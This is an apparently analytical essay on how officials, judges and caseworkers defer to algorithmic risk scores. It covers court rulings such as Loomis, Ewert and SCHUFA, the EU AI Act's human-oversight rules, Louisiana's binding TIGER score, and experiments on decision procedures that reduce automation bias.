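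Feedback about what later happened could also expose a fault, but neither the Dutch officers nor the Allegheny screeners usually got any, so the screeners' better results must have another explanation, such as their access to the records. Even with feedback, an officer whose clients had a displayed risk of 34% and a true risk of 39% would need to follow about 350 of them to have an even chance of seeing a difference too large to put down to luck. The whole probation service made that many assessments in about three days. But anyone checking its results would have had to separate prisoners from non-prisoners, because the errors in the two groups went in opposite directions and partly cancelled out.

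General suspicion of a score is no substitute for knowing when it is wrong. In *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (2013) use probability theory to show that a decision aid's usefulness depends heavily on whether its users can recognise when it, or their own judgement, is likely to fail. If they can't, it is counterproductive to consider the aid's advice but not always accept it.

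Suppose an officer overrides 40% of OxRec's wrong labels and 10% of its correct ones, and always chooses the correct label when she overrides a wrong one. In the simulation of general reoffending, 21 in every 100 labels were wrong, so she would correct about 8 and spoil about 8, leaving the number of errors about the same. In the simulation of violent reoffending, only 6 in every 100 were wrong, so she would correct about 2 and spoil about 9. To correct more labels than she spoils, she would have to be about 4 times as likely to override a wrong label as a correct one for general reoffending, and about 16 times as likely for violent reoffending.

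## What does the law require of officials who use scores?

Legal rules on risk scores mostly rely on officials to notice when a score should not be followed, but officials often can't tell. Courts and legislatures have usually let agencies use a score as long as a person makes the final decision. They disagree about who has to show that the tool works and about the consequences if an official simply follows the score.

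### A sentence in Wisconsin

The best-known American case is *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), decided by the Supreme Court of Wisconsin. Prosecutors charged Loomis with five offences over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part in it and pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The background report for his sentencing included a COMPAS assessment, which rated him high on all three of its risk scales. The report also included a caution that risk scores are not meant to determine how severe a sentence is or whether someone goes to prison.

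The judge nevertheless told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. He ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history on supervision and the risk assessment. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

Loomis argued that using the score had violated his right to due process (fair legal procedure). Northpointe treats the formula as a trade secret, so he could not check whether the score was accurate. He also said that a score based on group data denied him an individualized sentence, and that COMPAS wrongly took his sex into account.

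The court rejected all three arguments. On accuracy, it noted that the COMPAS report listed 21 questions with their answers, such as how often Loomis had been arrested (12 times). He could correct any mistakes and argue that other facts made the score wrong. On individual sentencing, it held that a judge who weighs the score with everything else can still disagree with it. On the use of sex, the court thought a tool that ignored it would misjudge both men and women, because men reoffend more often on average. The court did not rule on whether this violated the constitution's equal protection clause, because Loomis had not brought that claim.

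The answer on accuracy is the least convincing, because checking what was entered into a tool can reveal a wrong fact but not a mistake in how the formula weights the facts. A Dutch client could have confirmed every fact his probation officer entered into OxRec and still received a score calculated with the wrong formula.

### Considering a score without relying on it

The court allowed judges to use COMPAS as one factor when diverting low-risk offenders from prison, assessing whether someone can be supervised safely in the community, and setting the conditions of supervision. Judges may not use it to decide whether to incarcerate an offender or how severe the sentence should be. It also can't be the deciding factor in whether community supervision would be safe, and the judge must explain what other factors independently support the sentence.

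These limits are hard to apply together. Suppose two men with similar records are heading for prison for the same crime, and a judge diverts the one with the lower score. She has used the score for a permitted purpose, but it has also determined which of them is incarcerated.

Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. In Loomis's case, the only direct evidence of how much the score influenced the sentence was the sentencing judge's own account. At a later hearing, he said that the sentence would have been exactly the same without COMPAS. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin accepted this and concluded that he had given the score little or no weight.

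The judge may have been right that the score made no difference. Loomis had a long record, and his lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS. But people are bad at identifying what influenced them. The legal professionals whose sentences varied with a throw of the dice would probably have said that the dice made no difference. This judge was also defending his own decision, and he could always point to other reasons for it, because a score based largely on criminal history will usually agree with that history.

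### Warnings about a secret method

The court also required every sentencing report with a COMPAS assessment to carry a written warning, which should tell judges five things:

- Northpointe does not disclose how COMPAS weights its factors or calculates its scores.
- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS rates a disproportionate number of minority offenders as high risk.
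- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet completed a study of its accuracy in Wisconsin.
- Its developers intended it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The judges who wrote this list had trouble understanding the tool. Justice Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and received few answers. The court had also refused to let Northpointe submit a brief. She wanted trial judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record whenever they considered it.

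*State v. Loomis* (2017), a *Harvard Law Review* comment on the case, predicts that the warnings won't work. They encourage judges to be sceptical without telling them how much to discount a score. They mention that studies have "raised questions" about the scores of minority offenders, but not that ProPublica found Black defendants who did not reoffend were wrongly labelled as future criminals at nearly twice the rate of white defendants who did not reoffend. Northpointe disputes ProPublica's analysis. Judges also can't inspect the formula, and most probably wouldn't understand it if they could. Official endorsements and anchoring push them towards the score. The comment favours excluding tools with secret methods, or limiting their use until researchers have studied them further.

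The objection to the warnings is sound, but disclosure might not help judges much. A judge who saw COMPAS's weights still wouldn't know whether they were right. She would learn more from a local track record, such as the rearrest rates that New York calculated for each COMPAS label. Disclosure matters more for the defence, who could hire someone to test the formula, and for auditors like the Dutch inspectors who found the fault in OxRec's code. Experiments are needed to show whether warnings change decisions, and the comment reports no test of the Wisconsin wording.

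### Who has to show that a tool works?

Two years later, the Supreme Court of Canada's *Ewert v. Canada* (2018) dealt with a similar gap in the evidence. Jeffrey Ewert, who is serving two life sentences for murder and attempted murder, belongs to the Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples. He challenged five tools that the prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. One was Static-99, an earlier version of the scale that Dutch probation officers use for sexual offences. Researchers had developed and tested the tools mainly on non-Indigenous people.

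Ewert's expert thought the tools probably worked differently for Indigenous prisoners, but he could not say whether the difference was tolerable or serious. The prison service had known of the concern since 2000. It had studied some other tools and stopped using them for Indigenous prisoners, but it had done no research on these five tools. It still used results from some of the five when deciding on Ewert's security level, his requests for escorted absences and whether to recommend parole.

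A Canadian statute requires the service to "take all reasonable steps" to ensure that its information about offenders is accurate. A lower court had ruled against Ewert because he had not proved that the tools gave false results. The Supreme Court of Canada held that he needed to show only that the service had failed to take reasonable steps, which in practice might mean showing that it had some reason to doubt the tools. This lighter burden makes a large difference to a prisoner, who has no means of tracking thousands of others to test a formula.

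The government had defended the tools as objective and as a protection against bias in clinical assessments. Justice Wagner replied that if the service valued them for this reason, it had all the more reason to make sure they were accurate. A fixed rule can remove one psychologist's prejudice and still produce the same error for every member of a group. The concern is realistic, since the PSA predicted less well for Native Americans in Pennington County.

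The court held that the service must at least research the tools if it wants to keep using them on Indigenous prisoners, and may have to change or abandon them depending on the results. The court put this more strongly in its public summary, the *Case in Brief* (2018), writing that prison authorities must show that the tools are effective for Indigenous prisoners.

Ewert won a declaration that the service had broken the statute, but the court did not ban the tools. Two of the nine judges thought the statute required only accurate record-keeping. His constitutional claims failed because he had no evidence that the tools overestimated the risk posed by Indigenous prisoners. Loomis had also lost on constitutional grounds, so neither country's constitution gave prisoners much help. The outcomes differed because a Canadian statute made the agency responsible for accuracy. Wisconsin's court knew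 that nobody had validated COMPAS in the state, and it responded by telling judges so.

### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. There are exceptions, such as when the person consents. An organisation could apparently avoid the restriction by having an employee approve each result. But Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) points out in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* that many of the risks are similar when a person is involved, because that person may follow the computer blindly or use its advice to reduce her own responsibility.

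The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) faced this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. A lender had turned down a person known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells scores estimating how likely people are to repay their debts. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated a probability and that its customers made the decisions. The National Law Review explains that the court rejected this defence. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

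Otherwise, the court reasoned, a gap in the law could leave people unprotected, because the agency would say it had decided nothing and the bank would say a human had decided. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the court noted that a low SCHUFA score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases".

Under the ruling, deference to a score is a fact that somebody has to prove. The same score may be an automated decision at one bank and advice at another, depending on what each bank's staff do with it. A job title or a policy document stating that staff have the final say is not enough to settle the matter.

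However, the evidence the court cited is a form of agreement rate, so it does not show how many low-scoring applicants the bank would have refused anyway. The court did not require proof of this. Requiring it would leave most applicants without protection, because they can't find out what a bank would have decided without the score.

It is less clear how the test would apply to officials. Polish clerks, who almost never changed a profile, resemble the bank. Dutch probation officers, who departed from OxRec far more often, are harder to classify, and the court set no threshold. The GDPR also covers job centres and child protection agencies, but generally not the police or the authorities that carry out criminal sentences. A 2016 EU directive governs those and similarly restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. Courts may well read the two restrictions the same way, but the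 SCHUFA ruling concerned only the GDPR.

Under a test based on behaviour, an agency could also press its staff to override a score more often to show that they do not draw strongly on it. This would make decisions worse unless the staff can tell which scores are wrong.

### Automation bias in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates both the design and use of AI systems, and it sets strict requirements for those it classes as "high-risk". Gültekin-Várkonyi explains in *AI Literacy for Legal AI Systems* (2025) that these include systems that help judges establish facts or apply the law, such as predictive tools in criminal courts. The Act's high-risk list also includes some systems that assess the risk of reoffending for law enforcement.

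Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name, although legislation rarely names psychological tendencies.

The AI Act's duty to enable awareness of automation bias falls on the provider, usually the company that develops the system. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the consequences. A provider can write a manual and design a clear screen, but it has little control over the queue outside a Polish clerk's office or the supervisor who asks why she changed a profile. The Act separately requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the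 necessary competence, training and authority.

Awareness is also hard to measure. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes the difficulty of setting standards for when oversight is effective or when an overseer has recognised automation bias. An officer could attend a course on automation bias and explain the term correctly, but that would not show whether she would catch a wrong score. An inspector could test this better by showing her some scores with deliberate mistakes.

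Some simple risk scores may not be subject to these duties at all. Gültekin-Várkonyi notes that tools based on fixed rules may not meet the legal definition of AI, even though they can affect people just as much. The Act might therefore not cover a points scale that an official could add up on paper, even if it produces the same "high" label as a machine-learning model that the Act does cover.

Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July, the *National Law Review* reported that month. The European Commission's *Article 14* page shows the text as consolidated on 27 July.

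| System | High-risk duties apply from |
|---|---|
| New systems for listed uses, including courts and law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems for public authorities already in use when the duties begin | 2 August 2030, or earlier if the design changes significantly |

The last row matters most for the tools officials use today. If OxRec counts as AI and the Dutch probation service brings it back before December 2027 without changing its design much, the service could have until August 2030 to comply. Article 14 therefore doesn't protect anyone whose score an official reads this year.

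### When the law makes the score binding

Louisiana, by contrast, has removed the official's discretion. Its prison service uses a score called TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Gain Enhanced Re-entry). Under a law passed in 2024, prisoners need a low-risk rating to have a parole hearing, so those rated moderate or high risk can't put their case to the parole board.

ProPublica and Verite News reported in April 2025 on Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind man of 70 who used a wheelchair and had served more than half of a 20-year sentence for drug offences. He had taken classes, learned a trade and kept a clean disciplinary record. Two months before his parole hearing, officials wrote that his TIGER score put him at moderate risk and that he was no longer eligible. The score is based on factors such as work history, convictions and age at first arrest, and does not include what prisoners do to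 rehabilitate themselves. About 13,000 people, nearly half of the state's prisoners, had moderate or high ratings, though many of them would not have qualified for parole anyway.

One argument for binding rules is that officials who override a formula often make its predictions worse, and a parole board can be swayed by prejudice or bad publicity. A rule also treats people with the same score alike. But the research on overrides supports using a well-tested formula only to estimate risk. It doesn't show that a moderate risk should rule out parole, because that requires a judgement about how to weigh a prisoner's freedom against the chance of a new crime.

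A binding score also prevents officials from making an exception for a broken-leg case. Alexander's age and disabilities may have made him much less dangerous than other men with his record, and a parole board could have considered that. If the software miscalculates a rating, as OxRec did, there is no hearing at which the board could correct it, whereas Loomis could at least dispute his score before a judge.

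### A proposed rule on machine-generated evidence

Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would apply to machine-generated evidence that a party presents in an American federal court without an expert witness. If the evidence would have to meet the standards for expert testimony coming from a person, it would have to meet them coming from a machine. A judge would need to find, among other things, that it rests on sufficient data and reliable methods. The rule would exempt the output of simple scientific instruments.

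The federal judiciary published proposed Rule 707 in August 2025 and took public comments until 16 February 2026. A proposed rule then needs approval from several judicial bodies and the Supreme Court, and Congress can block it. On the usual timetable, Rule 707 could not take effect before December 2027.

Even then, it would hardly affect risk scores, because the federal rules of evidence mostly do not apply to bail, sentencing or probation decisions, and they do not bind state courts. In Wisconsin, Loomis argued that COMPAS would fail the *Daubert* test for scientific evidence, but the court declined to consider this because the state's rules of evidence don't apply at sentencing either. A prosecutor may therefore have to meet a stricter standard to show a jury a computer's fingerprint analysis than to show a judge a risk score for the same defendant.

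### Can a duty of oversight do harm?

Ben Green, who ran the pretrial experiment with Chen, thinks that laws requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require meaningful human involvement. He argues that they all rely on people to recognise and correct a tool's mistakes, which the evidence suggests people do badly.

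Green's larger concern is that the promise of human oversight lets agencies adopt flawed tools. An agency that had to defend a tool on its own merits might have to give it up, but if a person checks every result, the agency can present the tool's flaws as manageable. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the official who failed to override the score, rather than on the people who built or bought the tool. The Wisconsin court's reasoning fits this description well. It approved a tool that it did not understand and that nobody had validated in the state, partly because it expected trial judges to weigh the result with care.

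One reply is that officials sometimes do protect people. Allegheny's screeners often investigated families whose scores were far too low, and children in Colorado seem to have come to less harm when teams of workers could see a score and were free to reject it. Removing the official, as Louisiana did, doesn't fix a flawed formula, and it takes away the one person who might notice an unusual case. The AI Act also requires data quality and accuracy alongside human oversight, so an agency can't lawfully rely on human review alone.

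This is a good argument against abolishing oversight, but not against Green's proposal, which would require agencies to justify using an algorithm, produce evidence that their staff can oversee it, and submit the justification and evidence to public review before adopting it. The examples from Allegheny and Colorado support requiring that evidence. Staff in both places had records or colleagues to consult, so their success is little evidence that an officer with only a percentage and a form to fill in could do the same. *Ewert* already requires Canada's prison service to investigate whether its tools are accurate, but not whether its staff would notice inaccuracies.

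## Which procedures help people weigh a score correctly?

Green's proposal would require an agency to show, before adopting a tool, that its staff can oversee it. Agencies could try several simple procedures to help staff do this, such as having officers write down their own judgment before they see the score, or printing a warning beside it. Researchers have tested some of these procedures, mostly on people recruited online, and a few made participants' predictions worse.

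### Less reliance and better reliance

A procedure can make officials follow a score less often without improving their decisions. Suppose a tool labels 100 people, 80 of them correctly, so officials who accept every label make 80 correct decisions. After the agency adds a warning, the officials override 20 labels. Five of these overrides fix errors and 15 replace correct labels with wrong ones, so the number of correct decisions falls to 70.

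As in the broken-leg example, overrides raise accuracy only if more than half of them correct an error. An agency that tracked only its agreement rate might see the drop from 100% to 80% and conclude that the warning had eliminated automation bias.

To test a remedy, researchers therefore need to measure how often people accept wrong advice and also how often they are right overall.

### Deciding before seeing the score

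In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Green and Chen compared several ways of presenting a score. They recruited 1,156 people online to predict whether defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial, and 732 to predict whether borrowers would default on a loan. Each person gave percentage predictions for 40 real cases and earned more for accurate predictions. As in their earlier experiment, the researchers marked each prediction from 0 to 1.

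| What participants saw | Average mark, defendants | Average mark, loans |
|---|---|---|
| No score | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| The score with the case | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| The case, then the score after a first prediction | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| The score with the case, then the real outcome | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| (The score alone) | 0.803 | 0.823 |

People did best when they made their own prediction first and could revise it after seeing the score. In predictions about defendants, simply showing the score closed 46% of the gap between unaided people and the score alone, while asking for a prediction first closed 60%. This advantage was small and, for defendants, only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), but it also appeared for loans (p = 0.02).

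Part of the improvement came before people saw the score for a case. Their first predictions about defendants averaged 0.772, compared with 0.750 for people who never saw scores. Green and Chen think the first group had learned from the scores for earlier cases what a good prediction looks like.

Deciding first also reduced a racial difference. People who saw the score straight away tended to go above it for Black defendants and below it for white ones, and the two averages differed by 2.3 percentage points. Among people who decided first, the difference was 0.6 points.

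*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reported less encouraging results. The researchers asked 199 people online to look at photographs of meals, pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions but misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the questions. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. The researchers call these last three designs "cognitive forcing functions" because they are meant to make people think.

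| | Accepted the AI's ingredient when it was wrong | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Right ingredient, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 64% | 8% | 56% |
| Forced to think first | 48% | 27% | 57% |

Forcing people to think made them accept fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions, but they were hardly more accurate overall, so they must also have rejected more of its right ones. The averages imply that their accuracy on questions where the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%. The three forcing designs did not differ reliably, so this experiment gives no particular reason to have people decide before they see the AI's suggestion. People who liked and trusted the system more also tended to do worse on questions where the AI was wrong, so staff satisfaction is a poor guide to which design works.

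Neither experiment involved officials, and people have a better chance of spotting a mistake with a photograph of a plate of rice than with a percentage. Still, deciding first did not measurably reduce accuracy in either experiment, and it should weaken anchoring. If the Dutch probation service brings OxRec back, it could try this with little effort by asking for the officer's verdict before showing the result instead of just after.

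### Warnings

Wisconsin's courts have relied on written warnings since *Loomis*. Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested those warnings on 878 Americans with jury experience, using 50 past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years. According to Max Planck Law's summary of the experiment, *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*, the warnings changed participants' risk estimates and their confidence, but not their bail decisions. Participants also got no better at identifying who would reoffend.

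Simpler language made essentially no difference, and neither did telling people that machine predictions are not very accurate. To test whether participants had been sticking to a decision they made before seeing the prediction, the researchers removed that first decision, and the warnings still had no effect on bail.

The researchers eventually got people to follow the advice less by combining strong graphical warnings with feedback and payment for correct answers. But people then followed the advice less when it was closer to the truth, so, as in the example of the 20 overrides, relying on the tool less did not mean they used it better.

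A general warning, such as "some studies have raised questions," does not identify which scores are wrong. A specific one might help more. A Dutch officer who read "This score does not take psychosis into account" would know when to adjust OxRec's result and in which direction.

### Explanations of the score

Some of Green and Chen's participants saw a list of the facts that had pushed the score up or down. The researchers hoped this would stop people from counting the same fact twice, but it made predictions no more accurate than showing the score alone. Explanations did not protect Buçinca's participants from bad advice either. When the AI was wrong, only 8% of those who were immediately shown its suggestion and explanation found the right ingredient, compared with 49% of people who had no AI.

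One reason may be that people don't read explanations closely. Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that people take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent. An explanation would then be another cue of competence, like an expert's jargon.

Green and Chen also tested whether people relied more on the score when its prediction was closer to the outcome. In most conditions participants did not, and in three of the five conditions with defendants they relied on it less. This was a hard test, however, because if a man with a 20% risk is arrested, his score counts as a bad prediction even though nobody could have known beforehand that he would be. Participants saw only the facts used in the formula plus the defendant's race and gender, so they had little to help them recognise a mistake.

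An explanation could be more useful to someone who can check it. Allegheny's screeners, for example, could have checked the facts behind an AFST score against the family's records. An explanation would not have helped Dutch officers notice that OxRec was using the wrong formula.

### Feedback on past errors

Learning the outcome of each case made people worse at predicting. Green and Chen's participants who saw the real outcome after every prediction about a defendant did no better than people who had no score. The share of them who gave the same percentage as the score fell from 42.9% on the first case, before any feedback, to an average of 26.4% over the next 39 cases.

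The reason seems to be that an outcome is either yes or no. After seeing that a defendant with a 30% risk stayed out of trouble, people apparently concluded that the right answer had been 0%, and began to predict 0% much more often. Under the researchers' marking rule, that answer earns a lower mark on average. If 30 of every 100 similar defendants get into trouble, always answering 30% earns an average mark of 0.79, while always answering 0% earns 0.70.

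Feedback probably helped the laypeople in Dressel and Farid's experiment, but they only had to answer yes or no. For officials who estimate risk as a percentage, feedback on groups of cases would make more sense. An officer could learn, for example, that of the 50 clients she had given a 30% chance of reoffending, 14 did. She could then see whether her estimates were too high or too low, without the feedback suggesting that each one should have been 0% or 100%.

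### Showing how uncertain a score is

Some of Buçinca's participants saw the explanation and, when the AI's confidence in a suggestion was low, the confidence level too. They did not do measurably better than those who saw only the explanation.

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective American university in the 2022 admissions cycle. Admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application, with 10 for the applicants most likely to be admitted. They saw nothing about the score's uncertainty, so the experiment did not test the effect of showing it. The researchers had built two models of similar accuracy from slightly different past data, and they randomly chose which model's score the officers saw.

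The two models gave different scores to 73% of applicants, and when they differed, the average gap was about two points. The university admitted about 4.4% of these applicants when the higher score was shown and 4.0% when the lower score was shown. The difference of 0.42 percentage points could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21), and it did not grow consistently as the gap between the scores widened.

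Lee and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two scores had little effect, and that the data rule out an effect larger than about one percentage point. But when only about 4% of applicants get in, a one-point increase would raise an applicant's chances by a quarter, from about 4% to about 5%. The experiment makes a large effect unlikely, but there could still be one that many applicants would care about.

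The officers may have ignored the scores, given them little weight, or used them while treating a 6 and an 8 as about the same. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations. It also does not show how officers would have decided without a score, since every application came with one.

The result applies best to agencies that use scores as the university did. The university told its staff to treat the score as a rough guide to where to focus. The score came with no cut-off or recommendation, and officers could also read essays and letters. The Colorado child protection teams worked in much the same way. They were free to disregard the score and had time to discuss the rest of the file. A Kentucky judge deciding by phone in a few minutes, or an Allegheny screener who needs a supervisor's approval to override a default, is in a very different position. Admissions officers also have little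 reason to fear that one wrong decision will make the news.

### Frequencies and ranges

A label such as "high" hides uncertainty that a frequency would show. New York's probation service could write that of 100 people with the same COMPAS label, about 54 had a new arrest and 46 did not. Thompson and Schumann's students made different mistakes depending on the wording of a statistic, so replacing the label with a frequency might well affect decisions. Whether it would improve them depends on what officials currently believe. A judge who assumes that nearly everyone labelled "high" will reoffend would get closer to the truth, but one who distrusts the label might use the 46 people without a new arrest as a reason to ignore it.

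Presenting a score as a range could show how much it depends on the developers' choices. Suppose two equally good versions of OxRec gave a client a 27% and a 34% chance of any new offence. The first number is "low" and the second "medium", so an officer who saw both would know not to rely heavily on the label. But she might also think the range means the client is unpredictable, when it means that the two formulas give different results. An agency would have to test whether its own staff understand a range before relying on it.

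### Giving reasons for agreeing

COMPAS users and Dutch probation officers have to give reasons when they depart from a score, which makes agreeing with it easier. Requiring reasons either way would remove that advantage. In the earlier example, having to explain an override lowered a judge's threshold for detention from 20% to 10% when the tool recommended detention. If she also had to explain agreement, and doing so was equally burdensome, her threshold would return to 20%.

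This calculation assumes that agreeing with a score and disagreeing with it take equal effort to explain, but "I agree with the score" is quicker to write than an account of why it is wrong. The agency could instead ask everyone the same question, such as which fact outside the formula mattered most. Answering would still take time, and a Polish clerk with ten people waiting would probably paste in a standard answer.

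In one condition of Green and Chen's experiment, the form already contained the score's percentage, and participants had to change it if they disagreed. These participants' predictions were about as accurate as those of people who started with a blank form. Changing the answer took only a click, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of a written justification.

### What an agency should record

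An agency cannot find out whether its staff defer too much just by asking them. In none of Green and Chen's conditions did people who were more confident reliably predict better, and people's opinions of the score's accuracy did not reliably match how accurate it had been in the cases they saw. The agency needs to keep five things for each case:

| Record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The official's judgement before seeing the score | Shows whether she changed her mind |
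| The score she saw and the software version | Lets auditors recalculate it if they find a fault |
| Her final decision | Shows whether she moved towards the score |
| Her reason | Shows whether she used a fact the score left out |
| What happened afterwards | Helps show whether the change was an improvement |

With the first three, the agency can calculate the score's influence on each estimate, much as Logg's team calculated the weight on advice:

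influence = (final estimate − first estimate) / (score − first estimate)

Green and Chen left out cases in which the score and the comparison estimate were less than five points apart, because in those cases a tiny change would look like a huge influence.

A score can strongly influence officers without influencing them too much, so the agency should also check outcomes. Suppose officers' first verdicts differ from the score in 200 cases, and they switch to match it in 120. If the score turns out to be right in only 48 of those 120, the officers are deferring too much, because they would have done better to keep their own verdicts. If it is right in 84, switching helped, and the agency should check whether the officers were also right to keep their own verdicts in the other 80 cases. It should count switches to "low" and switches to "high" separately, because most people do not reoffend and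 a verdict of "low" will usually look right.

The official may have learned from earlier scores, as Green and Chen's participants did, so her first verdict is not exactly what she would have thought without the tool. An agency can get a better comparison by withholding the score in randomly selected cases. But *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions* (2025), which re-examines the Dane County trial, warns that the design of an experiment can affect how judges respond to scores. For example, a judge who gets a score in only some of her cases might pay more attention to it than one who sees scores every day.

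### Outcomes nobody can see

The fifth record is often impossible to complete. A defendant in jail cannot miss his court date or commit a crime in the community, so nobody learns whether he would have done either. If a child protection agency closes a report without investigating, it may never hear about later harm. For this reason, Green and Chen could use only defendants whom courts had released and loans that a lender had made.

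The missing outcomes can make a good tool look bad, or a bad one look good. Suppose a tool gives each of 100 defendants a 50% chance of arrest. A judge detains 70 of them and releases 30, of whom 6 are arrested. The agency sees an arrest rate of 20% and might conclude that the tool overestimates risk. But it can't tell from its records, which don't show how many of the 70 detained defendants would have been arrested if released. If 44 would have been, the tool was right about the group as a whole, and the judge skilfully chose the safest defendants to release. If only 14 would have been, the tool was badly wrong and the judge's choices were no better than chance.

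Decisions can also change the outcomes an agency does see. A social worker's visit may prevent the harm the score predicted, and the score then looks like a false alarm.

The word "release" in a court record can mislead. *Triage Score* (2026), which analyses an experiment with the PSA in Utah, uses it to mean that the judge did not require cash bail. The defendant may stay in jail anyway, for example because the new arrest broke the terms of his release on other charges. If an agency counted him as released and found no new arrests, it would wrongly treat this as evidence that the judge's decision was sound, even though he was in jail.

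Researchers can partly solve this problem by comparing strict and lenient judges, as Angelova and colleagues did, or by randomly choosing which of two equally good scores to show, as Lee and colleagues did. The second method measures part of a score's influence without outcome data. Child protection agencies can use hospital records to follow the families they did not investigate. Grimon and Mills used hospital records in Colorado and found signs of a benefit, but these records miss children whose injuries go untreated.
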